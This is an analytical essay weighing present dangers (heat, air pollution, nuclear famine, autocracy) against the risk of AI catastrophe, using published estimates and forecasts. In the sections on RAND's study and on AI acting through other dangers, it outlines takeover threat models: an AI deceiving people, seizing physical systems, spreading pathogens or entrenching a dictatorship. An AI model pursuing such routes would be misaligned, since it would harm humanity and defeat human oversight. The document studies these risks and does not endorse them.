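# Are present dangers already worse than any risk from AI? The argument, and the difference between not controlling a process and being unable to control it

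## The argument and the reply

Some researchers and executives warn that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could escape human control and do enormous damage, up to the extinction of humanity. A common response is that humanity already lives with dangers at least as bad. Several states hold nuclear arsenals, burning fossil fuels keeps warming the climate, and badly governed technology weakens democratic institutions. On this view, a hypothetical AI catastrophe should not be anyone's main worry. The usual reply is that people could deal with the older dangers by means they already understand but have not done so, whereas nobody may be able to control a sufficiently advanced AI system, however hard they try.

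A *present harm* is damage that is already happening, such as deaths from air pollution. A *risk* is a possible harm, described by its probability and its size. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths comes to a thousand expected deaths. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. *Superintelligence* means a hypothetical system far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

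A process is *uncontrolled* if some person or group could steer or stop it by known means but does not, and *uncontrollable* if nobody could steer or stop it, even if everyone concerned tried.

### Four claims in one

The argument has no canonical statement. It turns up in pieces, in essays and interviews whose authors are often talking about something slightly different.

Part of the argument comes from Peter Lunenfeld, who teaches design and media arts at UCLA. For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology developers, business leaders, academics and activists whether, by 2035, designers would build AI-powered systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. The canvassing was nonscientific, so the 540 replies show what some informed people think, not how common their opinions are. Lunenfeld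 answered no, and added that humans "are not in charge of those decisions now" and rarely or never have been. His examples were algorithms that control access to health care, economic metrics that impede action on climate change, and social media propaganda aimed at democratic institutions.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a related case some years earlier in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with Elon Musk's story about an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. He argued that corporations already behave like this AI, pursuing one goal without limit, destroying their competitors and never asking whether what they are doing is a good idea.

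Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a simpler comparison in September 2026. Between worrying about an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions and worrying about a virus that does the same, he said, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus" (Broad and Metz, *AI could possibly end humanity*, New York Times).

Lunenfeld, Chiang and Etzioni sound as if they are on the same side, but they are defending different propositions. The general argument runs together at least four:

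1. **Worst case.** No AI outcome could be worse than what existing dangers could do.
2. **Expected harm.** Existing dangers have the larger expected harm.
3. **Priority.** The next unit of effort (an hour of research, a million dollars, a day of a legislature's time) does more good if it goes to existing dangers.
4. **Nothing new.** Humanity already lives under processes it does not control, so AI adds nothing new in kind.

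One can accept some of these and reject others. A large enough asteroid would end humanity, so its worst case is as bad as any. But its expected harm is tiny, since Broad and Metz report that NASA puts the risk of such an impact this century at essentially zero. A danger can also have the largest expected harm and still be a poor use of additional money, if thousands of people already work on it or if nothing money can buy would help.

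### What each claim has behind it

The worst-case claim gets the least explicit defence. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND think tank, comes close to making it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025), where he calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns", more so than AI doom. He argues that killing every human would be hard, even for AI. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that this difficulty disappears once people have lost control. It argues that historical genocides needed little technology, and that an AI in power could take as long as it liked. This reply assumes that AI could take over, which is what sceptics doubt.

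The worst-case claim could also be trivially true. If nuclear war could cause extinction, then an extinction caused by AI would kill no more people, and the two worst cases would be equally bad. Since equal worst cases don't settle which danger to work on, we need probabilities, and the argument has to move on to expected harm.

Etzioni considers a disaster that kills millions and says that the virus is likelier than AI to cause it. Even if he is right, the comparison could come out differently for the billions of deaths that concern anyone worried about extinction. He also discounts AI because "we are very far away" from systems of the dangerous kind. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, also from September 2026, where he says that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether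 one is possible. If Newport is right, the probability of an AI disaster is close to zero, and the expected-harm claim is well supported however bad the worst case is.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, reconstructs a weaker version of the claim from the popular press under the name "the Argument from Human Frailty". According to this argument, AI causes serious trouble only in combination with human weaknesses such as gullibility and bad decisions, so serious harm is more likely than existential harm, and therefore more urgent. The last step doesn't follow, because a less likely harm can have a higher expected toll. To use made-up numbers, a 10% chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of 10,000, while a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths has an expected toll of eight million, which is 800 times higher.

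James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, explains to Broad and Metz why people might get such comparisons wrong: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." People who make the argument can use this to explain away the fear of AI. It would equally explain why people worry too little about nuclear weapons, but it can't be used to work out how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

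The most careful statement of the priority claim is the Brookings commentary of July 2025. It recommends that policymakers and AI researchers, whose resources are limited, spend most of their time on more urgent AI harms, and it treats existential risk as a problem that people will have to face later. The commentary is of limited use here because it compares AI harms only with other AI harms, leaving out nuclear weapons and climate change, and because its recommendation depends on there being plenty of time. In mid-2025 it could describe AI progress as slowing and say there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. AI systems have since advanced beyond that description, so anyone who defends the same ranking today needs other grounds.

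Attention is also limited. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that talk of existential risk diverts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power that is already under way. Some people suspect the companies of creating this distraction on purpose. Chiang considered that suspicion but sensibly dropped it, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain from such a distraction, was fairly relaxed about AI. Whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another is an empirical question.

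The nothing-new claim is the most philosophical of the four and has the best writing behind it. Besides Chiang, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as "slow AIs" in a December 2017 keynote, as Boing Boing (2017) reported. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give the fullest version. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) named *Behold the AI shoggoth* after H.P. Lovecraft's monstrous servants that rise against their makers, a popular image for language models among people who fear them. Farrell (2023) sets out the reasoning at length in *Shoggoths amongst us*. A market condenses into prices more knowledge than any single mind could hold. A bureaucracy does something similar with categories and rules, and a democracy with parties and polls. Each lets a society work at a scale that nobody in it can comprehend, and each sometimes harms people whom nobody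 meant to harm. Farrell sees a large language model as a recent addition to this group, because it condenses an enormous body of human writing. On his account, vast inhuman systems took over with the Industrial Revolution, and people have lived with them ever since.

Farrell's account depends heavily on the premise that none of these systems is intelligent or "capable of making choices on their own behalf." People who fear superintelligence fear a machine that could make such choices, so the family resemblance can't reassure them until someone shows that such a machine won't exist. Farrell also notes a difference that counts against his argument. People can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of a bureaucratic decision, but the inner workings of a language model are at present close to incomprehensible.

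*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, on the reference site Arbital, compares the two property by property. It argues that a corporation outperforms individuals on work that divides well among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On work that doesn't divide, the gain is small. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go about as well as its best player. A corporation also thinks no faster than its human employees, who might balk at a plan that killed them, and it has to deal with rivals and governments as clever as itself. A superintelligence might have none of these limits. This comparison describes what a superintelligence would be like if someone built one, so it doesn't make one more probable. But it does show that "corporations are bad and we survived them" is weak evidence about superintelligence.

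### Alexander's answer to Chiang

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted that capitalism optimizes for money and evolution for reproductive fitness, and that a future AI might likewise optimize for its own target without regard for anything else people value. But he rejected this resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, he argued, but that is no reason to think fusion power plants will never exist.

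Alexander also criticized the claim that technology billionaires project their own ruthlessness onto machines. He argued that anyone with a little ingenuity can tell that sort of story about anybody. For example, film stars campaign against global warming and Hollywood has a harassment problem, but we can't conclude anything about carbon dioxide from that. He also thought the history was wrong, because the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up.

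Several readers thought that he had missed the point. A Slate Star Codex commenter, komponisto, wrote that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang is arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires give for fearing machines. Chiang's later remarks on Ezra Klein's podcast support this reading. He said he tends to think that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, in a passage reproduced in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*.

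The rejoinder is about half right. Nothing Alexander wrote undermines the 2017 essay as a criticism of corporations. But Chiang also says there that the sincerity of the doomsayers "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon concerns him far more than a superintelligent AI. Those are judgements about AI, and the analogy does not support them. Support has to come from elsewhere in his work. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, his New Yorker essay attacks the assumptions behind the idea that AI programs could design ever better versions of themselves. That is an argument about probability. If it works, it supports the expected-harm claim without any need for the analogy between AI and corporations.

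### Hinton's contrast

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. That May he gave Reuters a short version of the reply, which appears in South China Morning Post's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’*. He called climate change a huge risk too, but said the advice there is easy, "you just stop burning carbon." With AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do." He sharpened the contrast in October 2024, on the morning of his Nobel Prize. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says that everybody knows what to do about the climate, and that the obstacles are a lack of political will and companies with large profits to protect. Whether the climate remedy is that simple is a separate question.

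This contrast is a reply to the nothing-new claim. If humanity has failed to cut its emissions because powerful people did not want to, that failure is evidence about what people do when they have a remedy. It is very weak evidence about a process for which nobody has one. Lunenfeld's statement that humans are not in charge does not distinguish the two cases, because it could mean that nobody steers or that a few people steer and the rest do not. He seems to mean the second, since he expects "already existing power structures" to take control of AI from the start. In the same Pew Research Center canvassing, Ben Waber, the head of a workplace analytics company, says outright that the humans with power inside the organisations will go on controlling these systems. Chiang's corporations also have people in charge of them, and his complaint that governments have hardly regulated the internet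 only makes sense if they could regulate it. In the vocabulary above, these processes are uncontrolled. Farrell's markets are a harder case, since nobody steers a price system as a whole, though legislatures do write many of its rules.

The contrast affects the priority claim through the nothing-new claim, but less clearly than Hinton's word "urgent" suggests. If the obstacle to climate action is will, another year of research into whether to burn carbon would achieve little, while a year of research into controlling AI might find the missing remedy, and might have to come before the dangerous systems do. But a known remedy is also a reason to spend, because replacing a coal plant has a fairly predictable result. Money for an unsolved problem may produce nothing, and Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes Hinton as "not sure there is a solution."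 So the contrast removes one reason for putting AI last, that it is more of the same, but the likely results of spending on each danger still have to be compared.

Hinton's point does not address the worst-case claim or the expected-harm claim. Nobody can control the weather, yet on most days it kills hardly anyone. Similarly, not knowing how to control an AI system does not show how much damage the system would do or how likely anyone is to build it. Etzioni could agree with everything Hinton says and still worry about the virus.

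Hinton's version also has a gap. If the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, someone could reply that the remedy for AI is to stop building it. More than a thousand prominent figures in technology had called for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems in a letter that spring. Daniel reports that Hinton thought a pause "utterly unrealistic", because China would carry on if the United States stopped. But he sees the same kind of obstacle in the climate case, where people know what would work and won't do it. The contrast is therefore more plausible for AI systems, meaning trained models and what they do, than for AI development, the human activity of building them. Hinton himself assumed that people can still steer development when he proposed to Nobel Prize Outreach that governments force the big companies to spend far more on safety research.

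## How large the existing dangers are: counted deaths and modelled catastrophes

The expected-harm claim depends on numbers, and very different kinds are available for each danger. Heat and dirty air kill people every year, and researchers can estimate how many. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers have to use simulations to estimate the toll of a nuclear war. For democracy, there are only estimates of how many people live under each kind of government.

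### Heat and dirty air

Death certificates rarely mention heat, let alone climate change, so researchers have to infer how many people would have lived longer in a cooler world. Lancet Countdown, a collaboration that tracks the effects of climate change on health, does this every year. Its *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality* (2026) estimates that heat killed a record 710,000 people in 2023 and attributes 71.5% of those deaths, about 508,000, to climate change.

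The researchers use a mortality database covering 129 countries to estimate how a place's death rate changes with temperature, and another model to extend these estimates to the rest of the world. They combine the results with total deaths for each year to estimate how many people died from heat at the temperatures that actually occurred. They then repeat the calculation with the temperatures expected without human-caused warming, and attribute the difference in heat deaths to climate change. The Straits Times' *Climate change must be declared ‘global health emergency’* says the method starts from heat deaths recorded by states, which makes it sound more like a count than it is.

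Lancet Countdown warns that the estimate may be too high, because the researchers assume that a given temperature is as deadly now as it used to be. If people have since bought air conditioners or learned to check on elderly neighbours, the true number is lower. The estimate also does not cover the full toll of a warming climate, because it leaves out deaths from floods, hunger and infectious disease and does not subtract the deaths from cold that milder winters prevent.

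Air pollution kills far more people. The main cause is fine particles, less than 2.5 micrometres across, which pass through the lungs into the blood and contribute to heart disease, strokes and lung cancer. Researchers again compare the actual world with an imagined one, this time without the pollution. Suppose that years of breathing a city's air raise the risk of dying from heart disease by 25%. Then of every 125 people there who die of heart disease, 100 would have died of it anyway, and researchers attribute the other 25 to the air. The attributable share is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the pollution divided by the risk without it. Here RR is 1.25, so the share is a fifth.

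The result depends on how clean the air is in the imagined comparison. The European Environment Agency's *Updated data shows over 220,000 premature deaths* gives 222,000 deaths in the European Union for 2024, counting only the effect of fine particles above the World Health Organization's guideline level. A stricter reference level would give a larger number for the same air and people.

Published totals also cover different kinds of pollution. The World Health Organization (WHO) attributes 4.2 million deaths in 2019 to outdoor air pollution, and 6.7 million a year to outdoor and household air pollution together, in *Ambient (outdoor) air pollution* (2024). It still used the larger figure in *A new roadmap towards improving air quality indexes* (January 2026). HuffPost Greece's *Ατμοσφαιρική ρύπανση* reports a newer estimate from the State of Global Air project of 7.9 million deaths in 2023,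 or about one in eight worldwide. The same article cites a 2016 World Bank report that put the toll at about 2.9 million. Much of the increase since that report comes from researchers linking pollution to more diseases and measuring exposure better, rather than from the air becoming deadlier.

The totals include smoke from wood fires, dust and other sources, so a comparison of AI with fossil fuels needs a smaller number. Lancet Countdown's 2026 estimate, as reported by The Straits Times, is that air pollution from fossil fuels causes 2.73 million deaths a year. The previous edition, Lancet Countdown (2025), put the figure at 2.52 million. The increase probably reflects a revision rather than a rise in deaths, because the average since 2016 is 2.78 million, according to Gândul's *Raportul Lancet Countdown 2026. Schimbările climatice accelerează criza globală de sănătate* (2026).

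Household smoke killed 2.0 million people in 2023 across the 65 countries in Lancet Countdown's *Data Explorer* (2026), down from 2.4 million in 2016. Much of the smoke comes from burning wood and other biomass. Adding this figure to the outdoor one would count some deaths twice, as Healthcare in Europe notes about the 2025 edition.

Adding the 508,000 heat deaths to the 2.73 million from fossil-fuel pollution gives about 3.2 million a year, so the claim that fossil fuels kill three million people a year is fairly well supported. The same figure is not well supported for climate change, because more than four-fifths of those people die from breathing pollution, and would do so even if carbon dioxide had no effect on temperature. Filters on chimneys and exhausts could save many of them without slowing global warming. This matters when people use the three million to rank climate change above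 AI.

Heat and pollution mostly kill people who are old or already ill, often by bringing a death forward. State of Global Air (2025) reports that among people over 60, 95% of deaths from air pollution come from chronic conditions such as heart disease, lung disease and dementia. A nuclear war or an AI takeover would also kill children and healthy adults. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would therefore make the existing dangers look smaller relative to these catastrophes, though the loss from pollution would still be enormous.

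### The famine after a nuclear war

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since then, though fallout from tests has caused cancers. People who call nuclear war a greater danger than AI are thinking of a war that hasn't happened.

The most widely cited estimate of the effects of such a war is in *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock, Scherrer and colleagues, *Nature Food*, 2022). Most of the deaths in it come from hunger, in countries that no bomb would hit. If the fires in burning cities are intense enough, their soot rises into the stratosphere and spreads around the world. There is no rain there to wash it out, so it can block sunlight and cool the ground for years.

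Xia and colleagues simulated the effects of soot from six possible nuclear wars. Five were between India and Pakistan, with different numbers and sizes of weapons, and the largest was the United States and its allies against Russia. They used a climate model to estimate the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight, a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a further model for fisheries. After the smallest war, global calorie production averaged about 7% lower over the following five years. After the largest, it fell by about 90% within three to four years.

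| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
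| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and colleagues calculated the last column from the harvests, assuming that international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to survive, 1,911 kilocalories a day, and gives everyone else nothing. The last column is the number of people who get nothing. It uses population and food data for 2010, when there were fewer than seven billion people, so the largest war starves roughly three-quarters of humanity.

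Some of these assumptions make the modelled famine worse than a real one might be. Countries with a surplus could go on exporting, and farmers could switch to hardier crops. Rivers, Hinge, Rassool and colleagues argue that trade, rationing and unusual foods such as seaweed could prevent much of the starvation (*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine in abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios*, 2024). Other assumptions make the modelled famine milder. No real government would ration so efficiently after a nuclear war, and the crop model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer.

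Researchers disagree most sharply about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, simulated the fire from a single detonation in detail and found that too little soot rose that high to cause serious cooling. Robock, Toon and Bardeen (2019) objected in a published comment that the simulated area, which resembled a suburb of Atlanta, held much less fuel than the dense cities of India and Pakistan. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist, Tang and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then varied the amount of fuel. With little fuel, the smoke stayed low and rain removed it. With a lot of fuel, it rose high enough to cool the climate, though for a shorter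 time than earlier studies had found.

The critics show that the death toll depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains and how it burns, which nobody can test at full scale, but they do not show that a nuclear famine is impossible. The US National Academies (2025), in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, found large uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on society. The table's figures are best read as conditional. For example, if a war puts 47 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and trade stops, about two and a half billion people go without food. Estimates of how likely such a war is have to come from forecasts.

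Nuclear war, as a cause of billions of deaths, is a risk, just as an AI catastrophe is. Nobody has observed a nuclear famine, and the estimate of its size comes from a chain of contested models. This weakens the argument, sometimes used to dismiss AI, that nuclear war is real while an AI catastrophe is speculative. Anyone who ranks nuclear war above AI already gives great weight to a harm that may never occur, and so cannot rank AI last merely because its worst harms have not occurred either.

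A sceptic can still point out that nuclear weapons exist, that two have destroyed cities, and that the physics of the explosion is not in doubt. Superintelligence doesn't exist, and Newport, as described above, doubts that anyone knows how to build it. This is a reasonable basis for thinking an AI catastrophe less probable. However, other evidence also bears on the probability, and the argument would no longer hold if someone built superintelligence.

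### People living under autocracy

The standard figures on democracy come from the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Thousands of country experts answer detailed questions on topics such as elections, courts and press freedom. V-Dem combines their answers with a statistical model and sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair.

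V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* estimates that 72% of the world's population, about 5.8 billion people, lived under autocracy in 2024, the highest share since 1978. It counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies. The population share is sensitive to how V-Dem classifies a few very large countries. India, which V-Dem considers an electoral autocracy, has about 1.4 billion people. A slightly higher rating that made India a democracy would lower the share to about 54%, even though conditions there would be almost the same.

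The 5.8 billion people living under autocracies can't be compared directly with the 3.2 million deaths from fossil fuels, because people survive living under an autocracy, usually for decades. Autocracies also range from North Korea, where the state has near-total control, to countries where opposition parties campaign, sit in parliament and occasionally win. Some autocracies have killed people on a huge scale. Tens of millions starved in China after 1958 under policies that nobody could safely criticize. But no single annual death rate from autocracy applies to all 5.8 billion people. Poor countries are more often autocratic and also have higher death rates for other reasons, so the effect of the regime is hard to isolate even in a careful comparison of mortality.

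Measuring the harm of autocracy in deaths would also miss most of what is bad about it. People object to losing their vote, being afraid to speak and having no protection against the police, even if none of this shortens their lives. One could put these losses and deaths on a common scale, but the result would depend mostly on the weights one chose.

In the argument about AI, badly governed technology is to blame, but V-Dem's totals don't separate its effect from other causes. Coups, economic crises and ambitious politicians were undermining democracies long before social media existed. The figures therefore show that a great many people live without democratic rights, but not how many of them would have those rights if governments had regulated technology better. The figures also describe only the present, while a tyranny meets the definition of existential risk only if it lasts. Some countries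 have recovered their democracies, so today's totals aren't evidence of a permanent loss.

### Harm that AI has already done

Judged by present harm alone, AI is far less dangerous than fossil fuels. The best-known record of its harms is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

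One of the older entries concerns Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018 while it was driving itself. Others concern fake pornographic images of real people, wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, and chatbots that gave dangerous advice. In some recent cases, families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot. The database can list an event like this based on the allegation, without waiting for a court to decide what caused the death.

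A count of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm, because one entry may involve a single embarrassed lawyer and another an algorithm that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Editors and volunteers rely largely on news reports, so they miss harms that journalists don't notice or that are reported in languages few contributors read. A rise of 56% could mean more harm, more use of AI at the same rate of harm, or more reporters interested in AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that finds incidents in the news automatically. It covers more events, but its total depends even more on press attention.

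The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. It treats several harms as established, including scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent. It also stresses that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain scarce, so even these experts have no total.

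The boundary between existing harms and harms from AI is also unclear. Lunenfeld's examples of existing harms included algorithms that control access to health care and propaganda on social media, both of which involve AI on a broad definition. Facebook's systems spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar before the massacres of 2017. One could count that damage under AI, under badly governed technology, or under neither, since soldiers did the killing. Someone who counts recommendation algorithms as a threat to democracy can't also say that AI has so far done almost no harm.

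Even on a generous definition of deaths caused by AI, nothing on record suggests a yearly toll close to air pollution's. The people who make the argument are therefore right about present harm, by a wide margin. That doesn't settle the claim about expected harm, because nuclear war also causes almost no present harm, and few of them would rank it last among the dangers.

### Could the existing dangers cause extinction?

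To defend the worst-case claim, one has to know how bad the existing dangers could get and show that AI could not do more damage, which requires an upper bound on the harm from AI.

Most specialists who have looked at the question doubt that nuclear war could kill everyone. If it could, the claim would be trivially true. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated, more than a billion people still have food at the end of the second year, and countries such as Australia do much better than the average. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that New Zealand and parts of Australia would probably escape direct attack and that the surrounding ocean would soften the cold. He sees no clear route from nuclear war to the death of every human, though he does not treat survival as certain, because the models could be wrong and a collapse of civilization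 might be permanent.

Climate change is even less likely to kill everyone directly. The scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change include immense suffering but not human extinction. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu, Depledge and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have neglected the worst possibilities, including extinction, and should study them seriously. They think warming could combine with war, famine and disease in ways that ordinary projections miss. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) reply that research already gives a great deal of attention to implausibly high emissions. Both sides could agree that nobody has shown a likely path to extinction.

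These doubts make the worst-case claim harder to defend. Suppose the worst nuclear war would kill five billion people and leave the rest to rebuild. An AI that killed everyone would be worse, because it would also kill the people a nuclear war would spare and prevent all future generations from existing. So a defender of the claim has to show that AI could not cause extinction.

The most thorough attempt to find such a limit is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer (who wrote the Scientific American article cited above), Lathrop and Moon. They asked by what physical means an AI could kill every human, rather than talking vaguely about superintelligence. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately trying to make the climate unlivable.

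Nuclear war looked like a poor way for an AI to kill everyone. The world has about 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and the winter afterwards seemed unlikely to finish off the survivors. Pathogens were harder to dismiss, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave some 800,000 people alive, many in isolated places, and the AI would have to hunt them down or wait for them to die out. Geoengineering would leave people fewer places to hide. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide, and an AI that could produce and release them in vast quantities might eventually make the whole planet too hot for humans. That would take a huge industrial effort over a long time, during which people might notice and stop it.

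Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. They thought this combination immensely difficult to achieve. They could not describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively be an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out.

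The study is good evidence that killing everyone is harder than much popular discussion suggests. But it doesn't provide the upper bound that the worst-case claim requires, because it doesn't rule out extinction. This doesn't show that extinction can happen, but the worst-case claim needs it to be impossible. The study also covered only methods that people can already describe. An AI much better at science than humans might find others, though we can't put much weight on weapons that nobody can specify. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI to detect all opposition would also be an existential catastrophe, and the difficulty of killing people on isolated islands would not prevent it.

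### AI acting through the other dangers

In all of RAND's scenarios, AI acts through a danger that people already worry about, by starting a nuclear war, spreading a disease or overheating the planet. Part of the risk from AI is therefore also part of the risk from nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change, so they can't simply be compared as separate risks.

The two dangers Etzioni compares, AI and a virus, can overlap. If an AI helped someone design a virus that killed millions, it would be unclear whether to count the deaths under AI or under the virus. The same problem would arise if a nuclear war began because a military AI system misread a radar signal. Forecasts of nuclear war and of AI catastrophe should both include that possibility. Adding the two forecasts would then count the same deaths twice, while counting those deaths only as nuclear would understate the risk from AI.

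The overlap also affects the priority claim, because money for some measures doesn't clearly belong to the present dangers or to AI. Keeping computers away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons reduces the danger from both AI and ordinary accidents. Checking orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for a terrorist or an AI system to build a pathogen. But such measures do nothing about AI risks that don't involve the existing dangers, such as a gradual transfer of economic and political power to AI systems. Work on those risks does compete with work on present dangers.

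## What forecasts and surveys say about the comparison

There has never been an AI takeover or a large nuclear war, so the probabilities in the comparison have to come from people's judgement. Several groups have forecast AI and other dangers side by side, and their forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Forecasts that put AI beside other dangers

Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and about one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change. These are one philosopher's judgements, and he warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even if he overestimated the risk from AI and underestimated the risk from nuclear war by that much, AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause an existential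 catastrophe. But a nuclear war that killed two billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, so Ord's ranking is weak evidence about expected deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people can forecast rare and distant events, asked about both kinds of disaster. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term and mostly geopolitical questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. They argued in teams for months and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. As *The Extinction Tournament* explains, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000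 people remain. The AI figures below are the ones in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.1% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, experts on that danger | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Extinction, experts on that danger | 3% | 0.55% |

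Different experts estimated the risks from AI and from nuclear war, so their figures don't show how any one expert ranked the two. The superforecasters estimated both. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. People could therefore cite the same forecasters for opposite conclusions, depending on whether they meant mass death or extinction.

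Expected deaths on the superforecasters' numbers depend on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. If AI and nuclear catastrophes of that kind kill equally many people, and we treat the medians as one person's forecasts, nuclear war causes more expected deaths than AI once the toll exceeds about 14% of humanity. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated, most of humanity starves. The forecasts therefore support a sceptic who ranks nuclear war above AI by expected deaths.

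The groups disagreed about the risk of extinction from all causes combined, not just AI. The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

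*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a case for trusting the superforecasters more than the experts. Participants who gave lower estimates of risk were better at predicting what other participants would say, those who gave high estimates showed signs of general pessimism, and the scant evidence on long-range forecasting also tended to favour superforecasters. The institute's later paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The median superforecaster thought an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July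 2025. This faster progress makes forecasts from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, look dated, but it doesn't show that extinction is more likely than the forecasters thought.

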